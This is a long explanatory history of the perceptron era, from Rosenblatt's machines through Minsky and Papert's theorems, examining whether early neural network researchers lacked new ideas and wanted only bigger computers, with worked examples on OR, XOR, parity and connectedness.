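# The charge that neural network researchers had no new ideas and only wanted bigger computers, from the 1960s to 2026

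## What a perceptron was, and what its critics claimed

A neural network is a computing system in which many simple units pass signals to one another over connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure presents examples and changes the connection strengths, or weights, until the outputs are right, so nobody has to write out rules for the task. Connectionism, the attempt to build intelligence this way, goes back to the 1940s and includes the language and image models of the 2020s. For much of the time in between, critics complained that connectionists had no new ideas and only asked for bigger computers. This complaint, "the charge" for short, dates from the 1960s, when it was aimed at perceptrons, a family of learning networks named by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. He had begun designing them in 1957 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York.

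### One unit learns OR

The basic part of a perceptron is the threshold unit, a model neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described in 1943. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold θ. Otherwise it outputs 0:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 if not.

A positive weight makes an input count in favour of firing, and a negative weight makes it count against.

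McCulloch and Pitts's units had fixed weights, and Rosenblatt added a rule for learning them. The rule compares the unit's output for an example with the right answer and changes nothing if the two agree. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the rule adds a fixed amount η to the weight of every input that was on. If the unit fired when it should have stayed silent, the rule subtracts η from those weights. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives the change in each weight as η(t − o)x, where t is the right answer, o the unit's output and x the input on that connection. The rule also lowers the threshold after a wrong silence and raises it after a wrong firing.

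One example is the logical function OR, which is 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1. Both weights and the threshold start at zero, η is 1, and training cycles through the four possible inputs in order.

| Step | Inputs | Right answer | Sum and threshold | Output | w₁, w₂, θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | 1, wrong | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 < 1 | 0, wrong | 0, 1, 0 |
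| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 ≥ 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 ≥ 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | 1, wrong | 0, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 ≥ 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 7 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 < 1 | 0, wrong | 1, 1, 0 |
| 8 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 ≥ 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 9 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | 1, wrong | 1, 1, 1 |

From here on the unit gets all four cases right. With both weights and the threshold at 1, it fires whenever at least one input is on, which is OR. It took five corrections, some of which partly undid earlier ones, as the threshold went up, down, up, down and up again. It isn't obvious from the table that this kind of back-and-forth has to end.

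### What the convergence theorem promises

If some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, and each example keeps coming back, the perceptron's learning rule finds a correct setting after finitely many corrections, from any starting point and in any order of presentation. This is the convergence theorem in Rosenblatt (1962), *Principles of Neurodynamics*. The first proofs were unclear enough to make "reasonable men" doubt the theorem, according to Novikoff (1963), *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later the best-known critic of perceptrons, told a journalist that he hadn't believed it at first either.

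Novikoff's own proof is short. The weights form a vector v, with the threshold as one more weight on an input that is always on. Every example whose right answer is 0 has its sign reversed, so a correct weight vector has a positive product with every example. Suppose that such a vector exists, scaled to length 1, and let γ be its smallest product with any example. Training starts with v at zero and η at 1.

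- Each correction adds an example to v, which moves v at least γ further in the direction of the correct vector. After n corrections v is therefore at least nγ long.
- A correction happens only when the product of v and the example is zero or negative. The squared length of v can then grow by at most R², where R is the length of the longest example. After n corrections the squared length is at most nR².

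Both statements can hold only while n²γ² ≤ nR², so n cannot exceed R²/γ². The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) calls this kind of result a mistake bound. For the OR problem, the bound is 27 corrections, compared with the five in the table. Rosenblatt had already warned that his bounds were poor estimates of the real number of steps.

All of this assumes that a correct setting exists, and for some very simple problems none does. Exclusive-or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so its threshold must be above zero. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight must be at least as large as the threshold. But then the two weights add up to more than the threshold, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. The rule therefore never stops making corrections on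 XOR.

The theorem also does not guarantee a practical number of corrections, because the bound becomes very large when γ is tiny, which happens when examples of the two classes nearly touch. It applies only to the training examples, and other theorems address how well the unit will do on new ones.

### The standard machine

A perceptron of the early 1960s had three layers of units. Sensory units registered the image. Association units were threshold units that worked as feature detectors. Each was wired to a few sensory units and fired when the points they registered were lit in a suitable pattern. Response units gave the answer. The wiring into the detectors was fixed, and the machine learned only the weights from the detectors to the response units. The rule that learned OR therefore works here unchanged, with detector outputs in place of the raw inputs.

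Rosenblatt's Mark I had 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. An electric motor turned a dial for each adjustable weight, and the machine filled a room. Olazaran notes that a machine with thousands of weights would have been impractically large using such parts. At the time, a bigger machine required more of this hardware, as well as more computer time for simulations.

In the Mark I, the wiring from photocells to detectors was random. Rosenblatt believed that the fine wiring of the brain was random too, and his colleague David Block defended the choice as a worst case, arguing that if a net with random wiring could learn, a carefully designed one certainly could. Other groups disagreed. At the Stanford Research Institute in California, engineers built Minos, a machine whose detectors were 100 photographic masks chosen to pick out useful features. Whether random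 or designed, the detectors did not change during training.

The obvious way to enlarge such a machine is to add detectors, and Rosenblatt expected from the start that this would help. Rosenblatt (1958), describing an earlier version with a different learning rule, predicted that a perceptron with 100 association units on each side of a two-way choice, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92 per cent of the time on shapes it had seen and 85 per cent on new ones. With more units, both rates would approach 100 per cent. In the 1962 book he gave a stronger result, that a machine with one detector for every possible image can learn any classification. With 400 photocells, each on or off, that would require 2⁴⁰⁰ detectors, a number with 121 digits. Rosenblatt called the construction uneconomical. He also proved that a machine with fewer detectors than images cannot learn every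 classification, and that as the number of images grows, the chance that it can learn a randomly chosen classification falls towards zero.

### Hidden layers, and why a step has no slope

A perceptron can compute XOR if it has the right detector. If a unit h fires only when both inputs are on, and has a weight of −2, then the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2h reaches a threshold of 1 only when exactly one input is on. But a person who already knew the solution put that detector in. For a problem that nobody knows how to solve, the machine would have to find its own detectors by learning the weights that lead into the middle layer.

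The examples used to train a perceptron give the correct output but not the correct states for the units in the middle, which form what researchers now call a hidden layer. Rosenblatt, who called these association units, recognised the problem and proposed a partly random procedure for training them. When changing the output weights failed to fix an error, the procedure picked association units at random, favouring those that contributed to the error, and pushed them towards the opposite state. He proved that with bounded output weights this finds a solution with probability 1 if one exists. In small simulations on telling horizontal bars from vertical ones, it helped perceptrons with 50 connections into each association unit but made little difference to those with four.

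A better-directed method would work out how much a small increase in each hidden weight raises or lowers the error. This is the slope of the error, and a threshold unit doesn't provide a usable one. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the output almost always stays the same, but occasionally it jumps from 0 to 1. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jump. This does no harm in the last layer, because the right answer is known and one can measure how far the sum lies on the wrong side of the threshold. Hardt and Recht point out that the perceptron rule is a case of stochastic gradient descent, the slope-following method that still trains most networks. But a hidden weight can affect the error only through a hidden unit's step, so the slope for that weight is zero or undefined.

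Backpropagation, which became well known in the 1980s, avoids this problem by replacing the step with a smooth S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the weighted sum. This curve has a slope everywhere, equal to the output times one minus the output, so the chain rule of calculus can be used to work out how to change each weight. For each output unit, the method multiplies the error by the slope of the unit's curve. For each hidden unit, it takes these values from the units it feeds, multiplies each by the connecting weight, adds them up, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own slope. It then changes every weight in proportion to the value at its receiving end times the signal it carried. With more hidden layers, the same calculation repeats, working backwards from the output. Olazaran traces the method to a rule that the Stanford engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff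 published in 1960, which measured error on the weighted sum before the threshold turned it into a 0 or a 1. Rosenblatt had used almost the same name for his random procedure, which computed no slopes. The convergence theorem doesn't cover backpropagation, and training can stall at a poor solution even where a good one exists.

### The rival for staff and money

Symbolic AI, which took shape between about 1955 and 1965, was another approach to building intelligent machines. Its practitioners write rules, and a program applies them to explicit symbols, such as logical statements, positions in a chess game, or facts about objects. Its leading figures were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, John McCarthy at Stanford, and Minsky at MIT. They were rivals of the perceptron researchers, but they also had an argument against networks. In 1968 Minsky wrote that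 symbolic programs solved much harder problems because they began with methods and facts suited to the task, while a network had to start from nothing. On this view, learning could wait until people better understood how to represent knowledge.

The symbolic AI groups also had most of the money. According to figures Olazaran cites, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency supplied about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, and it concentrated its support on a few centres, chiefly the symbolic groups at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. These grants also provided computers. Rosenblatt's main backer was the Office of Naval Research, and the Minos group had no digital computer for its experiments until June 1964. By then Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had left network papers out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the main anthology of early AI, because they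 judged progress in that line "barely discernible".

### Three claims in one complaint

Minsky recalled that by 1965 the network researchers were "trying to get money to build bigger machines" and seemed to be making no progress. His recollection contains three claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Part of the charge is that the field had no new ideas. Taken literally, this is a claim about what researchers thought of and tried, so it can be checked against their publications. Rosenblatt's 1962 book alone makes that claim hard to defend, since it includes a random procedure for hidden layers and chapters on networks with feedback. A critic more plausibly means that none of the new ideas worked, which is a question about results.

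Critics also claimed that larger machines would not fix the failures. Whether they were right depends mostly on what "larger" means. It could mean more detectors of the same kind, more layers, or more computation spent on training, and a proof about one of these, such as the limits that Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published in 1969, need not apply to the others. It also depends on whether a fix has to be practical. Rosenblatt, the leading connectionist, was closer to his critics on this point than their quarrel suggests. He listed excessive size first among the defects of his three-layer machines, and he put most of the blame on their inability to break a scene into parts. He gave the example of adding up a million digits. A perceptron that treats the whole sequence as one pattern must be able to represent all 10 to the power of a million possible sequences, while a system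 that takes one digit at a time and keeps a running total needs about 10⁸ states.

The remaining claim is that the money would do more good elsewhere. Showing that perceptrons had weaknesses isn't enough to settle this. It also requires estimating what symbolic AI would have done with the same staff, computers and years, and deciding how long to wait before comparing the results.

A critic can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. Someone could have said correctly in 1965 that ten times as many random detectors would not teach a perceptron to see. The same person could still have given bad advice about funding, if the field lacked a way to train hidden layers and a few more years of support would have produced one. A field can also be short of new ideas and still deserve bigger computers, if its old ideas are failing only because the machines are too small.

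## What the documents of 1958 to 1969 say

Rosenblatt made promises about larger machines before he had built a small one. On 7 July 1958 he demonstrated a simulated perceptron to reporters and officials at Suitland, Maryland. Research and Engineering (1958), a data-processing trade magazine, printed many of his remarks. The simulation ran on an IBM 704, a large commercial computer, and its task was to tell squares on the left of the visual field from squares on the right. Rosenblatt told his audience that if the 704 were "many times larger and faster" and had the right sensors, the same program would distinguish Fords from Chevrolets, Wagner from Mozart, and bombers from fighters. Later critics could have quoted this as evidence that connectionists put their faith in size.

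### The left-or-right test and the newspapers

Under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*), the New York Times reported on 13 July that the simulated perceptron had got 97 out of 100 squares right. Rosenblatt thought the self-teaching was the remarkable part. Without being told which squares were on the left, the program sorted them into two groups and gave each group its own response. Rosenblatt presented this as the first time a machine had formed a concept spontaneously.

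The task was about as easy as a visual task can be, though. A single threshold unit connected directly to the image can do it, with a threshold of zero and weights of +1 on every point in the left half and −1 on every point in the right half. That unit would treat circles and random blots the same way as squares, so a score of 97 doesn't show that the program could recognise a square. The score doesn't show much about sorting without a teacher either, because squares on the same side often share points and squares on opposite sides never do. A machine that groups images by the detectors they have in common would find this division more easily than almost any other.

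Rosenblatt replied that nothing in the program was specific to left and right, and that it could have learned to tell A's from B's equally well. He had other simulations, in which an experimenter supplied the right answers, and he wrote that summer that they had borne out the main predictions of his theory. But telling Fords from Chevrolets was still far beyond anything these programs had done.

The newspapers printed much larger promises. According to The New York Times of 8 July, the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The first model was supposed to take about a year and cost $100,000, and later ones would call people by name and translate speech. A newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt quoted it in the preface to his 1962 book and compared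 the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He thought so many scientists were hostile to perceptrons partly because of this coverage and partly because his own first reports lacked mathematical rigour.

Rosenblatt himself had done much to encourage the excited press coverage. In the summer 1958 issue of his laboratory's magazine, he announced that a machine would soon exist that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He looked ahead to spoken translation, automatic landing systems and a robot passenger for space exploration. He also stated, in simplified form, a theorem that one kind of perceptron could sort the contents of any environment into meaningful classes without help from a human operator. In the same article he cautioned that the cost of detector units would have to fall to a few hundredths of its current level, that nobody should expect practical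 applications in the immediate future, and that the next stage might take two years or ten. A reporter asked him what the perceptron was not capable of. "Love," he said. "Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short." Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) reprint this answer in *Perceptron*, a book of poems made out of the press coverage.

### Rosenblatt's own account of the failures

Rosenblatt's 1962 book gives a far more useful answer, because by then he could measure what the Mark I did. The machine could learn to name eight large block letters in varying positions, and all 26 letters of the alphabet if each stayed in one place, which Rosenblatt considered about the limit of its capacity. When he and his colleagues tried to teach it two typefaces at once, its accuracy never rose above about 85 per cent. He added that on a task that hard, the machine was likely to stop responding correctly to a letter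 if it was moved from where the machine had learned it. In 1958 he had expected a machine of roughly this size to distinguish the letters of the alphabet, and the Mark I barely met that expectation.

In the chapter that sums up the three-layer machines, Rosenblatt listed five deficiencies: excessive size, long training, dependence on a teacher, poor generalisation, and an inability to pick out the parts of a complicated scene. In principle, a large enough perceptron could still learn any classification. He noted that one could even learn to reproduce the behaviour of a digital computer if someone showed it every possible program with every possible set of data. But it would acquire none of the computer's logic, and it would probably fail on any program the trainer left out.

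He gave a similar account of shapes. A perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its visual field could not tell them apart in the lower half. When the test images had no points in common with the training images, it had essentially no ability to generalise. Training took a long time because a machine that generalises so little has to see an example of nearly everything. He wrote that a perceptron could learn checkers only if someone taught it the right move for every conceivable situation.

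Rosenblatt withdrew much of what he had claimed in 1958 about the need for a teacher. Three-layer machines that reinforced their own responses failed to settle into any useful state, "except under exceptional environmental and organizational conditions". A field containing only left squares and right squares was presumably one of the exceptions. In general, the trainer had to know the correct classification beforehand, and a machine that contained its own trainer would need what Rosenblatt called "some kind of homunculus".

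Rosenblatt worried most about separating figure from ground. When a field contained several familiar objects, a three-layer perceptron could not respond to them one at a time. He also blamed this weakness for most of the perceptron's excessive size, so on his account, simply adding detectors would leave the underlying problem unsolved.

He also reported his colleague R. D. Joseph's analysis of perceptrons with several layers of randomly wired detectors, none of which changed during training. As layers were added, each image came to excite its own, statistically independent set of units in the last layer, and every discrimination became equally easy. Hard discriminations improved, but telling horizontal bars from vertical ones became harder than it was with three layers. Generalisation also suffered, because two nearly identical images now looked as different to the output unit as two that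 had nothing in common. A critic in 1962 could have cited this result, from the leading connectionist's own book, to argue that bigger networks alone would not be enough.

Rosenblatt did have a proposal for generalisation. Objects in the world persist for a while and move, and he showed mathematically that a perceptron with a fourth layer could use this. If the connections between its middle layers changed as images succeeded one another, it could learn which transformations were common, such as a shift to the right, without labelled images. It could later treat a shifted shape as similar to the original. He believed that this kind of network could largely remove every deficiency on his list except the one about parts and scenes. Most of the evidence was equations, though, and he admitted that he had worked out few explicit examples.

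### What the critics printed

Minsky had published a similar diagnosis in January 1961 in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the whole field. Rosenblatt recommended it to his own readers as an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition". Minsky accepted that a layer of learned weights was a sensible way to combine many weak pieces of evidence, but he doubted that random wiring would supply evidence worth combining. He argued that randomly wired nets could probably never recognise a class like "figures with two separate parts", and could not even match a shape against a template unless they had already seen it in nearly every size and position. In his view, random wiring was extremely unlikely to produce a useful abstract feature, and a perceptron had no way to do better than chance.

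Minsky's point bears directly on network size, although he didn't put it that way. If useful detectors are very rare, building more random ones is a slow and expensive way to find them. The argument doesn't apply to a network that can improve its own detectors.

Another argument in his survey does apply to such networks. Suppose a machine wins a game of chess after making a million internal decisions. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works if the decisions contribute more or less independently, but a machine built like that can't solve difficult problems. If the decisions build on one another in a hierarchy, and the machine learns in steps small enough to be safe, the running time becomes enormous. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem, and his impression was that many people working on random nets didn't feel its urgency. That may have been true of some of them,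 but probably not of Rosenblatt, whose random procedure for correcting hidden units was an attempt to solve exactly this problem. The book that describes the procedure came out only after Minsky's survey.

Feigenbaum and Feldman left neural networks out of their 1963 anthology because progress was "barely discernible". They were criticizing the field's results, not a shortage of ideas.

*Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Minsky and Papert, is famous for its theorems, but it also contains non-mathematical criticism of perceptron research. They wrote that most of the literature on perceptrons was "without scientific value", and that they would not usually name the works they were criticising. They estimated that as many as a hundred groups had taken up Rosenblatt's model, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems, but their performance deteriorated very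 quickly as the problems got harder. Making the system larger or running it for longer usually didn't help much. Where a machine did succeed, Minsky and Papert suspected that a small part of the network was responsible and the rest contributed little.

That passage comes closer to the charge than anything else in these texts. It is an empirical claim about larger machines, and it fits the Mark I's trouble with a second typeface. But Minsky and Papert gave no figures for it, and they named so few of the works they had in mind that a reader could not easily check whether the disappointing machines had failed because they were too small, lacked a training method, or were badly set up. The passage also contains no accusation that network researchers had run out of ideas or wanted only hardware. Elsewhere in their introduction, Minsky and Papert wrote that the early enthusiasm had brought exciting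 new ideas and that the solemn experts who complained of exaggerated claims had on balance been wrong. The version of the charge that mentions bigger machines and money comes from Minsky's later recollection.

### What the researchers asked for

Proposals for funding are a better test, since a researcher who only wanted a bigger computer would presumably have asked for one there. On 9 March 1965 two engineers at the Stanford Research Institute, the home of Minos, asked the US Air Force to extend a contract by a year. Their proposal, *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements* (Duda and Nilsson, 1965), summarised what four years of work had established. The main questions about a single threshold unit had good answers. Researchers knew which problems it could solve, how to train it, and its capacity, meaning the number of random patterns it could learn to divide into two classes, which is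 twice the number of its adjustable weights. For networks of such units, the theory remained incomplete "despite considerable effort". That seems a fair reading of "barely discernible" too, since researchers had made plenty of progress on the single unit but not much on putting units together.

Duda and Nilsson had too many candidate designs. One was the committee machine, in which an odd number of trained threshold units vote and the majority decides. Another kept several sets of weights for each class and chose the class with the set that gave the highest sum. Every design had more than one plausible training rule, and it was usually easy to argue informally for any of them but hard to prove anything. So they proposed to test the designs against one another on standard artificial patterns, measure how fast each one learned and how many errors it made on new examples, and then focus the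 theoretical work on the designs that did best. They also set aside some time to explore quite different designs.

The group intended to use an SDS 910 or a Burroughs B5000, both ordinary commercial computers, for all of this work, and asked for no larger machine. A sceptic could reply that the designs differed rather little from the single unit. In the committee machine, for instance, training changes the voters' weights but not the majority rule. That is a fair criticism of the quality of the ideas, but it is a different complaint from saying that the group wanted only hardware.

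R. A. Stafford of the Philco Corporation went further in a paper on multilayer learning, which he gave in November 1963 at a symposium run by the Office of Naval Research and which appears in the proceedings, *Self-Organizing Systems, 1963* (Garvey 1963). Stafford wanted to train units in more than one layer, and he began by allowing only positive weights between units. Switching any unit on can then only push the final output towards "on", so every unit that needs changing should be switched on if the correct output is "on", and off if it is "off".

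To decide which units to change, Stafford added a single adjustable bias to the weighted sum of every unit. Suppose that the output should be on but is off. The trainer raises the bias until the output comes on, then slowly lowers it. The output goes off again when one unit's sum drops below zero. That unit gets the ordinary single-unit correction, the output comes back on, and the trainer keeps lowering the bias until it reaches zero with the output still correct. This method chooses which hidden units to correct without using slopes. Because it picks units that were already close to changing, it should do little damage to what the network has learned from other examples.

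Stafford also argued for size, treating a few spare units as part of the training method. He wrote that a network should have more units and weights than the minimum for the task, because it learns quickly only when a great many different settings would work.

He tested a simplified version, without the bias procedure, on an IBM 7090. The network had six inputs, ten units in one layer, eleven in the next, and a fixed majority vote at the end. For comparison, he removed the connections between the two trained layers, so that all 21 units received only the six inputs and voted directly. Each network had to learn four functions, including parity, which is true when the number of active inputs is odd. The table shows the average number of errors each network made before it got all 64 possible inputs right, over three runs of each function. An ideal learner would make about 32 errors.

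| Function to learn | Two trained layers | One trained layer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable by a single threshold unit | 45 | 43 |
| First random function | 86 | 114 |
| Second random function | 82 | 85 |
| Parity | 57 | 54 |

Stafford called the comparison "chastening". The second trained layer had barely helped, and most of the one large difference comes from a single bad run. When he cut the network to 12 units, the extra connections hindered the network because a few units, often only one, were receiving nearly all the corrections. He expected the bias procedure and a device for resting overworked units to fix this, but he had no results for either, and he said that no effective theory was known. The tests also did not measure generalisation, since the networks saw all 64 cases during training. Stafford had new ideas and a modest computer, and he reported that the part he had tested didn't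 yet work.

Rosenblatt asked for new ideas as well as bigger computers. He closed his 1962 book with 15 problems for future study, and nearly all of them call for theory, simulation or physiology. The fourth is to find an efficient way to train the connections into the middle layers. He could only await "new insight into possible mechanisms" for separating figure from ground and for recognising relations between objects, two problems he called the most baffling obstacles to abstract thinking. He also remarked that researchers had not yet reached the limits of useful simulation on conventional computers, which is evidence against the charge that he only wanted bigger ones.

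Rosenblatt did want special hardware. In 1958 he told the press that a perceptron might do in a few thousandths of a second what took the IBM 704 some 15 or 20 minutes, and that it might take hundreds of 704 memories to match the memory of a desk-sized perceptron. By 1962 the hardware he wanted needed a cheap component that could store an adjustable weight and a cheap way to wire up very large numbers of them. He judged the Mark I's motors and patch panel "intolerable" for a very large system.

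The best evidence for the critics is the large machine that Rosenblatt's group at Cornell University went on to design. In the book, he explained that he wanted to build an audio perceptron for speech instead of simulating it because he was mainly interested in how it would perform under realistic conditions. This was because the theoretical problems of pattern recognition had "all been solved on paper", he wrote, at least so far as speech resembled other sequences of sensations. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own list of unsolved problems.

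The machine, the Cornell group's biggest, was called Tobermory, after the talking cat in a story by Saki. It had 45 input units, 1,600 association units in one layer and 1,000 in the next, and 12 response units. All of its 12,000 adjustable weights lay between the last 1,000 association units and the 12 response units. Learning from an error could therefore change how much each of those association units influenced the responses, but not what the units detected. The group already had the idea of adapting earlier connections and was working on the theory. The collection of Cornell papers that Rosenblatt (1963) edited opened with a mathematical study by Harry Kesten of four-layer perceptrons whose middle connections adapt.

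## What the theorems proved about larger machines

All of Tobermory's 12,000 adjustable weights fed its response units, and a laboratory with more money could have built the same design with 12 million. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked what machines of this kind could compute, whatever their size. They defined a perceptron as any set of fixed detectors feeding a single threshold unit. They saw no value in experiments that ignored obstacles bound to appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

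A machine that learns by adjusting weights can fail at a task for three reasons. There may be no setting of the weights that computes the function, a setting may exist but require weights too large to store, or the training method may take too long to find a workable setting. Minsky and Papert proved results of all three kinds, nearly all of them for machines with one layer of learned weights.

### Exclusive-or by averaging

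One threshold unit can't compute XOR, because each of its two weights would have to reach the threshold alone while their sum stayed below it. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967), an earlier paper with many of the book's results, gives another proof that looks roundabout for two inputs but works for any number.

Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ computed XOR. XOR gives the same answer when its two inputs trade places, so the unit would still be correct if its weights were swapped. Averaging the two versions gives a third correct unit, in which both inputs have the weight w = (w₁ + w₂)/2. Its weighted sum is wt, where t is the number of active inputs. This sum must be below θ when t is 0, at or above θ when t is 1, and below θ again when t is 2. But the graph of wt is a straight line, which can't go up and then come down, so no such unit exists.

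### Order, and why parity needs a detector that looks at everything

The order of a yes-or-no property is the smallest number k such that a perceptron can compute the property with detectors that each depend on at most k points. The number of detectors is unlimited. OR and AND have order 1, and XOR has order 2.

Some visual properties have a surprisingly low order. In a convex figure, the midpoint between any two points of the figure also lies in the figure. A perceptron can therefore have one detector for each pair of points, which fires when both points are in the figure and their midpoint isn't, and accept the figure if no detector fires. Each detector depends on only three points, so convexity has order at most 3. But a property of low order can still require many detectors. The Mark I's 400 photocells form 79,800 pairs, and the machine had 512 association units.

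Parity, the property of having an odd number of active inputs, is at the other extreme. Its order on n inputs is n.

The proof begins by replacing every detector with a combination of simpler ones that Minsky and Papert called masks. A mask fires when all the points in a particular set are on. For example, a detector for "x₁ on and x₂ off" equals x₁(1 − x₂), or x₁ − x₁x₂, which combines two masks. Any detector that depends on k points expands this way into masks of at most k points, so the replacement never raises the order.

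The next step is the averaging trick from XOR. Parity doesn't depend on which inputs are active, only on how many, so one can average the weights over every possible rearrangement of the inputs and still have a correct machine. All masks of the same size then have the same weight. Let bⱼ be the weight for masks of j points. When t inputs are active, the number of masks of size j that fire is the number of ways to choose j things from t, which is t for j = 1, t(t − 1)/2 for j = 2, t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6 for j = 3, and so on. The weighted sum minus the threshold is therefore

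P(t) = −θ + b₁t + b₂t(t − 1)/2 + b₃t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6 + …

If no detector looks at more than k points, P is a polynomial in t of degree at most k.

For the machine to compute parity, P must be negative at t = 0, positive at t = 1, negative at t = 2, and so on up to t = n. (There are only finitely many images, so a tiny shift of the threshold keeps P from being zero at these points.) P therefore crosses zero at least n times, but a polynomial of degree k crosses zero at most k times. So k is at least n, and at least one detector must depend on all n inputs.

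A perceptron whose detectors each look at only n − 1 of its n inputs can't compute the parity of all n, no matter how many detectors it has. It fails even if every detector computes the parity of its own n − 1 inputs.

However, the theorem requires a correct answer on every image. With 400 inputs, order 60 is enough to be right on more than 99 per cent of random images. A random image nearly always has between 170 and 230 active inputs, and a polynomial of degree 60 can change sign at the right places across that range. But a machine built from masks in this way would have more than 10⁷² of them.

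### Weights that double with every input

A designer could give up on small detectors and supply masks of every size. Some setting of the weights then computes parity, and it comes from multiplying out a product:

(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂) … (1 − 2xₙ).

Each factor is 1 when its input is off and −1 when it is on, so the whole product is 1 if the number of active inputs is even and −1 if it is odd. Subtracting the product from 1 and halving the result gives parity itself. For three inputs the product is

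1 − 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 4(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − 8x₁x₂x₃,

and parity is therefore

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃.

With one input active this comes to 1, with two it comes to 2 − 2 = 0, and with three to 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. The weights are 1 for single points, −2 for pairs and 4 for the triple. Their size doubles with each point added to the group, so the largest weight for n inputs has size 2ⁿ⁻¹.

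No cleverer choice of weights for the masks avoids this. Suppose that the sum must be at least 1 for odd images and at most 0 for even ones, so that a small disturbance can't flip the answer. Let S(t) be the averaged sum with t inputs active. For three inputs, the weight of the triple works out as

b₃ = S(3) − 3S(2) + 3S(1) − S(0).

The two odd terms contribute at least 1 + 3, and the even terms can't reduce the total, so b₃ is at least 4. The same calculation for n inputs gives at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the size in the formula. In *Reading Perceptrons*, a close study of the book's mathematics, Liu (2023) identifies this result as the book's Theorem 10.1. Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron built only from masks needs all of them to compute parity. With 20 inputs, it needs about a million masks and a weight of 524,288.

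They concluded from results like this one that, for more than about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the whole range of weights. They added that storing the weights for parity takes about twice as much memory as listing every even image, which makes it hard to believe that the machine has grasped what those images have in common.

The consequences for learning are worse. Rosenblatt's rule, with a step of 1, changes a weight only when the detector on that connection has fired. The detector with the largest mask fires for just one image, the one with every input on. If the weights start at zero, they remain whole numbers, so the margin of 1 holds, and the machine must make at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ corrections on that image. With 60 inputs and a million corrections a second, this would take more than 18,000 years. A computer twice as fast could handle one more input in the same time.

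The convergence theorem still holds here, because the number of corrections is finite. Minsky and Papert thought the theorem offered only empty reassurance, since a machine with finitely many settings could also find a correct one by trying them all. They wanted to know how much faster a perceptron learned than a machine that did this.

### Connectedness

Few practical tasks require finding the parity of an image. Judging whether a figure is all in one piece seems much closer to ordinary vision, and Minsky and Papert found that local evidence is not enough for that either.

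Their simplest result applies to detectors of limited diameter, each of which sees only a small patch of the image. An example figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both pieces join it to the same bar, the remaining bar is left on its own, so the figure is in one piece only when the two ends differ.

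Suppose the bars are so long that no detector covers both ends, and both pieces start at the top. The figure is then disconnected, so the perceptron's sum must be below the threshold. Moving only the left piece down connects the figure, so it must raise the sum by some amount a that is enough to reach the threshold. Moving only the right piece down also connects it, so it must raise the sum by some amount b that is also enough. When both pieces move down, each detector responds as it did when only the piece at its end moved, so the sum rises by a + b. This puts it even further above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies a disconnected figure as connected, however many detectors it has.

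Detectors that look at a limited number of points, scattered anywhere, are harder to rule out. The proof uses a grid of 2m + 1 rows, each 4m² squares long. Every odd-numbered row is black, and the m even-numbered rows can have any pattern of black squares. The figure is connected exactly when each even-numbered row has at least one black square joining the black rows above and below it.

Averaging the weights over all rearrangements within each even row turns the perceptron's sum into a polynomial in the row counts y₁, …, yₘ, with degree at most the perceptron's order k. Minsky and Papert then set yᵢ equal to (t − (2i − 1))² and let t run from 0 to 2m. For m = 2, as t goes from 0 to 4, y₁ takes the values 1, 0, 1, 4, 9 and y₂ takes the values 9, 4, 1, 0, 1.

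| t | Black squares in first even row | Black squares in second even row | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | yes |

Every odd value of t empties one row, and no even value empties any. The sum therefore has to cross the threshold 2m times. Because the counts are squares, the sum is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k, so k must be at least m. The grid has roughly 8m³ points, so the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points.

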